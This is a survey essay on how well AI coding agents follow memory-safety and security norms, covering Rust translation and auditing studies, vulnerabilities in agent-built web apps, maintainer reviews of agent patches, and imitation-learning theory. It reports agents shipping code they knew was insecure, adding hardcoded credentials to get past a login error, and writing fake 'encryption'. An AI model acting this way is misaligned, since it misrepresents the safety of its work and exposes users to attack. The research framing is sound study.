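Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrans*, write that language models frequently resort to unsafe blocks or raw pointers when the compiler rejects their code. Yet the researchers found very little of this when they used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to translate C solutions for 104 contest problems into Rust. Their system, AdaTrans, returns compiler errors and test failures to the model with advice on how to repair each kind.

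About 1.2% of the programs that AdaTrans produced and validated contained an unsafe block, or one program in each run of the experiment. That program copied the C original's global tables, which any part of the code could change. The same model, given a plain request without AdaTrans's repair advice, had almost the same rate, 1.05%, although Liu and colleagues credit that advice for the low figure. c2rust, an older translator that follows fixed rules, used unsafe blocks in every file, and those blocks contained 98% of its lines. It also solved more of the problems than AdaTrans, 96% compared with 81%, because it reproduces what the C code does almost step by step.

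Counting only validated programs leaves out many attempts, because the plain model solved a problem on the first try only about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues also trace one difficult problem through 14 attempts. The first draft used global variables that need an unsafe block at every access, and these disappeared only after AdaTrans restarted from scratch for the second time. The finished program had no unsafe code, so it would count as evidence that the model avoids unsafe code.

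*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with newer models. It reports that models use unsafe constructs by default when translating eBPF programs into Rust. eBPF programs are small programs that the Linux kernel runs to monitor or filter what the system does. The Rust versions use a library named Aya, which has functions that check the type of what a program reads and report failures, but a program can bypass them and use the kernel's raw interface.

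The researchers gave 51 C programs to each of four coding agents and asked for Rust versions. All 204 translations compiled. An automatic checker then rejected any that broke Aya-specific safety rules, for instance by using the raw interface where a checked function exists, or by ignoring an error. In a second set of trials, the agents could use HEIMDALL's checks and correct their work:

| | Obeyed the safety rules, agent alone | Obeyed them, with HEIMDALL | Unsafe operations per program, agent alone | With HEIMDALL |
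|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 51 | 50 of 51 | 18.0 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 of 51 | 50 of 51 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 of 51 | 44 of 51 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 of 51 | 45 of 51 | 26.4 | 26.7 |

The agents obeyed far more of the rules with feedback, but the number of unsafe operations did not fall. Aya requires most of these operations. GPT-5.4 had a low count because it tended to put a kernel read inside one function and call it repeatedly, while the other models wrote out the unsafe operation each time. Both versions do the same thing when they run, so the count is almost useless here for judging how carefully a model worked.

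Many of the violations were also less alarming than "unsafe" suggests. A typical one involved settings that a user supplies before the program starts, such as which process to watch. Aya has a function for reading these settings, but the models often declared an ordinary global variable and read it directly. The program compiles and loads, but the user's setting may have no effect. This looks like the mistake of a good C programmer who is new to Aya. Other violations were dangerous. For example, some translations copied a fixed number of bytes from a string that could be shorter, which can expose neighbouring kernel memory. The C originals had the same bug.

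The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks were so different. A contest program reads some numbers, computes an answer and prints it, and Rust's standard library has safe tools for all of that. An eBPF program has to read memory that belongs to the kernel, so even the translations that Dasu and colleagues proved equivalent to the originals averaged 15.5 unsafe operations. Liu and colleagues also looked for unsafe blocks in programs that had already passed their tests, while Dasu and colleagues checked every translation against rules about a particular library. A high failure rate was more likely in the eBPF study because the agents working alone received only the request and the C file, and because the rules targeted interfaces the researchers had seen models misuse.

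The results suggest that models seldom write unsafe Rust when a task gives them no reason to, but often choose the wrong kind of unsafe code when it does. A much larger project falls between these two cases. Bun (2026) describes how its developers used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to do much of the work of rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in Rust. They were tired of fixing memory bugs in the original, which they had written in a language called Zig. According to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), about 4% of the new code, some 27,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. Some of this is unavoidable because Bun shares memory with a JavaScript engine that manages its own. The percentage also doesn't measure how much of the unsafe code is correct.

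### Agents as auditors

Agents have been much better at finding memory faults than one might expect from the code they write. Many Rust packages, called crates, wrap a C library, making unsafe calls internally and offering safe functions to other programmers. Such a crate is sound if no program written entirely in safe Rust can use it to cause undefined behaviour (behaviour the language places no limits on, such as reading freed memory).

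Soundness is hard to achieve because the C library's rules may appear only in its documentation or source code. For instance, the crate ssh2 has a function that returns text stored in a buffer owned by the C library, and the next call to the function frees that buffer. Rust's compiler doesn't check for this, so it accepts a program with no unsafe code that keeps the first text, calls the function again and then prints the first text from freed memory.

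Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, had agents audit 16 widely used Rust crates that wrap C libraries. The agents read both the Rust and the C code, then wrote programs to reproduce the soundness bugs they found. Momeu and Sen confirmed 284 defects, all but eight of which came with such a program. Of the 284, 225 were undefined behaviour, 36 were unsafe functions or blocks with inadequate safety documentation, and 23 were differences in behaviour between the crate and the library it wrapped. They reported 83 of the defects, and maintainers have fixed 26 and rejected none. Most of the defects appear only when a program uses the crate in an unusual way, so they are not ready-made attacks.

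Microsoft's FORGE Lab had similar success with an AI-powered scanner, which found several memory faults in Rust's standard library, including some that safe Rust code can trigger (Bae, 2026, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*). Experts evidently break the norm too, even in code that other programmers rely on for safety.

These audits are strong evidence of competence. To find the fault in ssh2, an agent has to work out which call frees the buffer, notice that the Rust types don't express this, and write a program that exploits the omission. No familiar pattern in the code reveals the fault, so a model that knew only what safe code looks like could hardly do this repeatedly in unfamiliar libraries.

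Audits are much weaker evidence of a model's habits when it writes code. An auditor's task is to look for faults, whereas a programmer usually has to remember the norm while trying to make something work. A programmer also has to avoid every fault, while an audit can succeed by finding one. In a separate experiment, Momeu and Sen ran 24 audits of a single crate, git2, with Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The audits found 51 defects that were not already public, 15 of them in only one audit. An agent that misses a fault in two audits out of three is still a useful auditor, but it would write dangerous code if it overlooked faults that often while programming.

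In the same experiment, much depended on the instructions even in auditing. When Momeu and Sen simply asked for defects, both models looked for memory faults and wrong behaviour. Opus 5.5 never questioned whether an unsafe function was sufficiently documented, and DeepSeek did so only by repeating a public complaint. The agents also tended not to confirm their findings. Opus 5.5 had sanitizers available but saved a sanitizer's report for only 3 of its 99 findings. When the instructions included rules about evidence, it saved one for 48 of 100, and the share of its findings that met the researchers' standards rose from 51% to 81%.

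A judge rated only one of the agents' 838 findings false, even though hundreds of them rested on argument alone, without confirmation. Their true accuracy is probably a little lower, because the judge was another Claude model and the agents could read public bug reports, but in a sample of 33 findings with runnable programs, 31 reproduced fully. The agents lacked the professional habit of giving a maintainer proof that doesn't depend on trusting them, though they could supply it as soon as somebody asked.

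*Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to models' habits when writing, because its agents wrote code of the same kind. The agents, mainly using Claude Opus 5.5, wrote safe Rust interfaces to two large C libraries, libgit2 and ffmpeg. They worked from a specification that people had reviewed, used ready-made components designed to prevent common memory faults, and tested each part with sanitizers. Other agents then reviewed the work and fixed 8 defects in one interface and 13 in the other that could cause undefined behaviour from Rust.

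That is a small number for interfaces covering hundreds of functions and types, and only 1.6% and 0.4% of the public functions that users should normally call were unsafe. But the writers were strongly encouraged to follow the norm and still left faults that reviewers of the same general ability could find. The figures do not show how many faults the reviewers missed, or that people would do better. Audits of the git2 crate, which covers more of libgit2, found 36 cases of undefined behaviour, and Momeu and colleagues note that people have so far written most such interfaces by hand.

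### Comments that vouch for unsafe code

Rust's convention for commenting unsafe code makes the difference between style and discipline unusually easy to see. Programmers are expected to put a comment beginning with the word SAFETY next to unsafe code, explaining why it is safe. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025) gives an example from the standard library's heap, a data structure that keeps its largest item at the top. The unsafe code rearranges the heap from its first item, and the comment explains that this code runs only when the heap isn't empty. If someone later changed another part of the library so that the code could run on an empty heap, the comment would be false but would look just as authoritative.

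A linter, a tool that checks code for style and common mistakes, can report a missing SAFETY comment but cannot check whether an existing one is true. HEIMDALL, for example, has the compiler reject any unsafe block without a SAFETY comment. This feedback gives a model a reason to write a comment but no reason to work out whether it is true.

Researchers do not seem to have tested directly how often the safety comments that models write are true. The nearest evidence concerns how models read other people's documentation. When Momeu and Sen explicitly asked agents to check whether the documentation of unsafe functions was sufficient, no audit found more than three problems. The agents reported 17 problems across all the audits, and only six came with a program that obeyed the documentation and still caused undefined behaviour. Four of those six concerned the same function, from_raw, whose documentation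 does not mention that it takes ownership of the pointer passed to it. A caller who follows the documentation may therefore free the same memory twice.

The two models that scored these 17 findings disagreed about whether they mattered. One rated 14 as trivial, and the other rated 14 as real defects. On a random sample of 50 findings of all kinds, the same two models had agreed on 47.

*LLM4C2Rust* (2026) uses a simpler test of whether models describe their own code accurately, though with older models. It compares the number of unsafe constructs a model reported in its Rust translation with the number the compiler confirmed. For one program, GPT-4o reported 25 uses of raw pointers and the compiler confirmed 34. OpenAI's o3-mini was noticeably less accurate. The test is simpler because counting raw pointers only requires reading the code, while writing a true safety comment also requires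 working out what the rest of the program can do.

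## What reviewers find in software built by coding agents

The designers of benchmarks such as CWEval choose in advance how to attack each program, so they have already decided which rule matters. People who ask an agent for a real application seldom spell out the norms it should meet. A request for a page where patients can see their appointments probably won't mention that patients must not see each other's. Mistakes in real applications can also hurt people. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined live websites, including a healthcare provider's site that exposed a large amount of customer information because it did not properly check who was requesting it.

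### Applications built by prompting an agent

Vibe coding means describing an application to an AI agent and leaving most of the programming decisions to it. In a study first released in June 2026, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for traces of two agents, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They removed trivial, enormous and purely instructional projects, which left 38,078. They then kept the 9,041 in which an agent had made the first commit (a saved change) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. Of these, 984 were live web applications, from which the researchers randomly selected 200.

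Two AI agents audited each application twice, using different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and kept only faults that an AI had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an attacker's input could reach the weak point and tried a harmless attack on the live site, cutting the list to 1,287. Two researchers then independently checked each remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. They rated about two thirds of these as high or critical in severity. At least one turned up in 182 of the 200 applications (91%).

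The researchers read the code, its comments and its history to work out how each vulnerability had arisen. They identified eight failure modes in three classes. "Memory" here means keeping track of requirements as a project grows, not memory safety.

| Class | Failure mode | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (13.5%) | Incomplete change propagation | 110 | The agent protects new routes with an access key but leaves 11 older ones open. |
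| | Forgotten obligations | 50 | A comment says to add password checking later, and the live site logs in anyone who gives a registered email address. |
| Objective (23.1%) | Demo-oriented design | 174 | A function named "encrypt" only converts secret tokens to Base64, which anyone can reverse. |
| | Function-fix side effects | 100 | To get round a login error, the agent adds a second login route with fixed credentials. |
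| Knowledge (63.4%) | Insecure instructions | 9 | The project's instructions ask for a letter-shifting cipher to protect a secret key. |
| | Hallucination | 13 | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist, and its error handling hides the failure. |
| | Hidden security rules | 658 | The code writes outside text into a web page without escaping it. |
| | User-dependent security | 72 | The agent exports database backups, and the user publishes them along with the code. |

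Hidden security rules, the largest group, are rules that safe software has to follow but that the request does not mention. In the example, the application takes a response from an outside source and puts it into the page with document.write, a command that makes the browser treat text as part of the page's code. Escaping replaces the characters that have a special meaning in that code:

```html
<script>steal()</script>                 <!-- the browser runs this -->
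&lt;script&gt;steal()&lt;/script&gt;     <!-- the browser displays this -->
```

Without escaping, the page is open to the same script attack as the one SafeCoder wrote. The page looks the same with or without escaping until somebody sends hostile text, so a user trying out the application would not notice the omission.

Deng and colleagues class these cases as knowledge defects, but an agent can omit a precaution either because it doesn't know the rule or because it fails to apply it. Their follow-up experiment suggests that agents often know the rule. For each of 70 vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the fault and had an agent rebuild the same feature three times. When GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, was given a short request, the fault came back in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). When the request also said that the code should be ready for production, the fault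 came back in 23 (11.0%). For hidden security rules, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The added phrase names no rule, so the model must already have known many of the rules it now followed, though the agents that built the original applications may have known less.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than Terra, with a rate of 26.2%. Detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, and the researchers think this was because the agent followed them too literally and used less of its own judgement. Across all eight combinations of model, prompt and tools, the fault returned in 434 runs. In 90 of these, the agent acknowledged the risk and still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. These 90 runs are more direct evidence of a gap between knowledge and its application than a comparison of quiz scores with coding scores, because the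 agent showed the knowledge and failed to apply it in the same piece of work.

The 91% figure is harder to interpret because it describes public projects that still carried an agent's traces and that people had hardly edited, and there was no matching sample of hand-built sites. Human teams also write temporary code and forget to replace it, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, but reviews and release checks catch some of it. Half of the 9,041 projects went from first commit to last in about eight days or less, which left little time for reviews or release checks. The faults therefore reflect the user's decisions as well as the agent's, most obviously when the user published the backups.

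### Patches that pass the tests

Established projects have maintainers, who know the unwritten norms and decide which changes to merge into the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers to review 296 patches that agents had written for 95 past issues in the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a patch as correct if it passes automatic tests. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which were released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025.

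Maintainers' judgements vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, or 34.9 points lower before the adjustment.

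The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance wordy or inconsistent with the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not solve the problem. More of Opus 4's failures concerned quality alone, and Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

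A patch that works but ignores the project's conventions has nearly the opposite fault to read_values, which looked professional and failed. So METR's overall rejection rate does not measure style without discipline. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The reviewers did not know who had written each patch, though they may have recognised some of the human ones.

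Missing tests were a common problem in METR's earlier and much smaller study, *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had inadequate documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. They did not review human patches in the same way.

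One of the agent's functions from that study, which cuts out part of a text, contains a small but telling fault:

```javascript
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
```

The length of a list is never negative, so count is always at least 1. The check looks like a precaution but never does anything, though it is harmless here.

For later models, the closest evidence is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and the criteria for grading them. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on those same 50. These scores are weighted marks from tests and a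 grading model, so they are not comparable with METR's acceptance rates. They are also out of date, because Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

One of the tasks shows how a complaint about quality can concern a principle. The request was to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds a prefix and prints to the standard error output. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this:

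```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
std::cerr << "third line\n";
```

The user sees the right text because std::cerr is the standard error output. But the function is meant to let programmers control all warnings from one place. If someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the second and third lines would still go to standard error. A test of the program's current output can't detect this problem, but a maintainer who knows what the function is for will notice it.

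### Acceptance and rejection in live projects

Maintainers have more at stake in their everyday decisions than paid reviewers do, but their reasons are harder to recover. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests (proposed changes) that maintainers had marked as AI slop. By the end of July 2026, maintainers had marked 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects and merged only 11 of them. The reasons they gave included changes with no apparent value (92), too little evidence of testing (67) and fixes that did not fix the problem (64). Another 46 were speculative, such as a repair for a fault that could not occur in practice. One would expect such changes from an agent that had learned what a fix looks like but not when code needs one.

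However, in 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason, and in 117 they said only that the work looked AI-generated. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample, which included only work that a maintainer had already condemned, so it can't show how common such work is. Rejections are also a poor guide to code quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that only 22% of 600 rejected pull requests from agents in its 2026 sample had failed because of the code itself. Another 31% failed for reasons such as duplicating existing work or adding a feature nobody wanted. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists seven reasons for rejection that appeared only for agents' work, including distrust of AI-generated code.

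Acceptance isn't proof of quality either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster and maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program handled inputs that the tests did not cover. In the wider sample of 1,262 of agents' performance changes, acceptance depended heavily on the agent's track record in the project, and they found no sign that it depended on the kind of fix or the accompanying tests.

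### Counting security patterns in human and model code

None of these studies compares agents' security habits with people's on the same tasks. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, attempted this in July 2026 with 528 pieces of code for 31 tasks, such as storing passwords or verifying login tokens. Nine open-weight models wrote 411 of them, and 117 came from answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. For each task, Rashidi listed secure and insecure patterns and searched the code for them:

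score = secure patterns found / secure patterns listed − insecure patterns found / insecure patterns listed

Each score is the fraction of secure patterns present in the code minus the fraction of insecure ones, so code with three of four secure patterns and one of two insecure ones scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The models averaged 0.40 and the human answers 0.12. People more often used weak password hashes or inserted a user's text directly into a database query, while the models more often wrote a secret key into the program, usually as a placeholder that a careless user might leave there.

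The comparison somewhat favors the models. Many popular Stack Overflow answers are old. They average 14 lines of code, compared with 50 for the models, because they often answer a narrow question and leave the rest to the reader. A longer program has more room for every pattern on the list. Some tasks also had no human answers.

Even a perfectly matched comparison could not separate style from discipline, because the detectors are regular expressions and do not follow what the program does. Rashidi states that they show a pattern is present and do not prove correct use. Consider a program that hashes a password with bcrypt, a well-regarded method, and then saves the wrong variable:

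```python
hashed = bcrypt.hashpw(password, bcrypt.gensalt())
save_user(name, password)        # should be: hashed
```

A detector that looks for bcrypt scores this version the same as the correct one. As with counting overflow checks, a model that had learned only the visible style could get a full score.

When asked for code that fetches a web address supplied by a user, one model wrote a comment saying that a production version should validate addresses against an approved list. But the code fetches any address, which could let an attacker reach private systems through the server. The model could state the rule, and a crude detector might count the comment as validation.

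Rashidi concludes that models do well when the safe choice is a familiar library but lose their advantage when they have to anticipate a threat the request does not mention. This conclusion is consistent with Deng and colleagues' hidden rules, but the human evidence for the two main examples is thin, with two answers for fetching web addresses and seven for running system commands.

A repair test gave similar results, with exceptions. Rashidi gave the models 21 short programs, each with a known vulnerability, and counted a repair as successful if it replaced the insecure pattern with the expected secure one. The models succeeded in 77% of 131 attempts. They repaired unsafe database queries, which have a standard replacement, in 27 of 28 attempts. A Python program that let users read files outside the intended folder needed a new check, and only 2 of 7 attempts succeeded. But in languages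 other than Python, the models replaced a weak password hash, another standard substitution, in only 7 of 14 attempts. In 16% of all attempts, they removed the insecure pattern without adding the expected defence. Some of those programs may have been safe by another method that Rashidi's detectors could not recognise.

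## Why demonstrations alone leave the principle open

Finished code shows where a programmer put a check, but seldom why. A learner that has only the code must infer the reason, and more than one reason may fit. Suppose every training example that copies a user's data looks something like this:

```c
void set_user_name(struct user *u, const char *data, size_t len)
{
    if (len > sizeof u->name)
        return;                             /* too long */
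    memcpy(u->name, data, len);
}
```

The function memcpy copies len bytes into a space of fixed size, and the comparison prevents the copy if they would not fit. A learner could conclude that code needs a check whenever the length is untrusted, meaning that someone outside the program can choose it. It could also conclude that code needs a check whenever the function mentions a user. Both rules fit the examples perfectly. They part when the learner has to load an icon from a file:

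```c
void load_icon(struct icon *ic, const unsigned char *file)
{
    size_t len = file[0] + 256 * file[1];   /* length stored in the file */
    memcpy(ic->pixels, file + 2, len);
}
```

The file's creator chooses the length, which can be up to 65,535 bytes. The rule about untrusted lengths requires a check here, but a learner that follows the rule about users will omit it and write the function above, which lets an attacker overwrite memory with a hostile file.

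Suppose the examples also include functions that copy a fixed number of bytes, never mention a user and have no check. They then cover two of four kinds of function:

| | Untrusted length | Fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a user | Examples have a check | No examples |
| Does not mention a user | No examples | Examples have no check |

The examples don't show whether to check in either empty cell, so four rules fit them: check if the length is untrusted, if the function mentions a user, if both are true, or if either is. Another million examples of the kinds already covered would not eliminate any of these rules, but one example from each empty cell would leave only one. Chi and colleagues deliberately filled the equivalent cells by crossing objects with physical laws, but real code varies in so many ways that no training set could cover every combination.

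A language model also has prior knowledge. It has probably read that this kind of bug comes from untrusted lengths, not from the word "user", so it might find the right rule from a single example. But the word "user" is much easier to detect than the origin of a number. The theorems that follow cover what examples can guarantee, not what a particular model will learn.

### Inferring what the expert wants

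Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind an expert's behaviour, meaning the score that the expert gives each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal, and there are usually a great many. One of them gives every situation a score of zero, which makes all behaviour equally good, including the expert's.

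A single decision about a length check shows how this happens. Let k be what it costs the programmer to write the check, L the loss they suffer from an overflow, and p the chance of an overflow without the check. Writing it is optimal if

pL ≥ k

Suppose p is 1 in 20 in every demonstration and the programmer always checks. An observer learns only that L is at least 20k, which is true of all these people:

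| | k | L |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about memory safety | 1 | 500 |
| Likes the look of checks, doesn't mind overflows | −1 | 0 |
| Is indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 |

If a new compiler made overflows impossible, a programmer who writes overflow checks for memory safety would stop, while one who writes them because they look good would continue.

Ng and Russell's general condition is also a set of linear inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as follows. For every action a,

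(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states when the expert acts, and P_a gives the corresponding probabilities for action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total reward from each state onwards. So the condition requires the expert's choice to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those action a would lead to, which is always true if R is zero in every state.

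Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it can still lead to the wrong motive. If k and L can each range from −100 to 100 in the example, the margin pL − k is widest, at 105, when k = −100 and L = 100. Those values describe a programmer who hates overflows and also loves writing checks for their own sake.

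More varied cases are a better remedy. If the programmer skips the check when p is 0, they aren't writing checks for appearance's sake. If they also skip it when p is 1 in 1,000, L must lie between 20k and 1,000k, and further cases would narrow the range. Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to recover the reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant. The zero reward still fits, however many environments the learner tries. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a similar result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) for experts whose choices are partly random in a known way. Both proofs assume that the observer knows how the expert turns wants into actions.

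### Experts who make mistakes

Because programmers make mistakes, the same code can fit several different goals. Suppose a programmer checks 37 of 40 untrusted lengths. They may want safe memory and have forgotten three checks. They may have left those three out on purpose. Or they may want overflows and usually prevent them by mistake. The last explanation is absurd, but the code alone doesn't rule it out.

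Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases:

planner(reward) = behaviour

An observer sees only the person's behavior. Any reward function can produce that behavior when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always acts that way. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

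Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Given a program for the behaviour itself, a few more lines are enough to produce any of these:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
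- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. Preferring simpler explanations also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we negate the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is unchanged. The new program is barely longer, but it describes a person with the opposite preferences.

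The argument that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones is less secure. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions were mistakes and how strong each bias is, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires information beyond the behaviour. They offer this as a conjecture and support it with evidence such as people's disagreements about what is rational. All the results also depend on using a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code.

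People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that do not come from observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations. A language model could acquire something similar from human writing, which is full of apologies, bug reports and notes such as "fix missing length check". These also need interpretation, since a reader has to assume that people who apologise for a bug didn't want it. But a model that has learned this assumption will have little trouble recognising three missing checks as mistakes.

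### Signals that accompany the expert's action

A learner can also go wrong by copying what the expert does without representing what the expert wants. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is a result of braking and not a reason for it.

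The rule "brake when the light is on" can be very accurate in testing. Suppose that in every 1,000 frames of video the driver brakes once, for 30 frames in a row, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule is then wrong on only two frames, when the driver presses the pedal and when they release it. That makes it 99.8% accurate, on new recordings as well as old ones. But if the rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light stays off until something presses the pedal.

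De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, networks given the previous action predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than networks without it, but played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving simulator. A network given the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 versus 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had more collisions (an average of 6.5 versus 3.4). The collision figures varied widely between runs.

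Language models could plausibly make the same mistake, because they also read back what they have just written. A programmer who has decided to check a length may first write the comment "validate length". The comment predicts the check well, but both come from the programmer's judgement that the length is untrusted. A model that learned only to write the check after the comment would predict human code well, but would omit the check from its own code whenever it left out the comment. To expose this, a test would have to remove the comment and keep the untrusted length.

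De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network act on different subsets and scoring the results. Either way, the learner gets information that the recordings lack. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that works from recordings alone. It replaces the new data with an assumption that the misleading signal is the expert's previous action.

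### How errors add up over a long task

The brake-light rule failed because its own actions led to situations that the recordings didn't cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much such errors can cost. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction e of steps, measured in the situations the expert gets into, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

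learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²e

Take a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If every mistake cost one step and had no further effect, the expected cost would be Te, or 0.1. But a mistake may put the learner in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it gets every later step wrong. With the same chance of a first mistake at each step, the expected cost is then at most

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

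or about 5. It is worse if the mistakes come early. An average rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step, and losing all 100 steps 10% of the time costs 10, which is T²e. A task twice as long could cost four times as much. For the brake-light rule, e is 0.002, and over 1,000 frames the bound is 2,000. The worst possible driver could only incur a cost of 1,000, so the rule's excellent accuracy guarantees nothing.

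The bound is a worst case, and in many tasks the extra cost grows more slowly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is at most uTe, where e is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But the learner also has to know how to recover, and demonstrations by an expert who avoids mistakes seldom teach that. The paper's method, DAgger, therefore lets the learner act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats the process.

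Later work has shown that growth with T² can be avoided even without this help. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners trained, as language models are, to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. For a given number of demonstrations, its upper bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner uses one set of weights for every step, and the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitation worse.

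The last condition is hard to meet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can again grow with length when the model cannot represent the expert. This can happen because the model is too small or because the expert acted on information the model doesn't have. For example, a programmer may run a debugger or ask a colleague before writing a line, and the finished code doesn't contain what they learned.

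Even when Foster and colleagues' conditions hold, their guarantee covers only tasks like those in the demonstrations. The rule about users and the rule about untrusted lengths give the same results on such tasks, so a learner could learn either one and still satisfy the guarantee.

### What finished work leaves out

Published expert work mostly shows situations where things had already gone right, because the author has removed the mistakes they caught. Checks that found nothing leave even less trace. A programmer may trace every call to a function, establish that the length is always 16, and so leave out a length check. A programmer who never thought about the length would write the same code. A model that learns from thousands of unguarded calls therefore cannot tell from the calls alone whether a guard was left out through judgement or neglect. Code reviews and version histories preserve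 some of the missing reasoning, and developers can pay for more of it.

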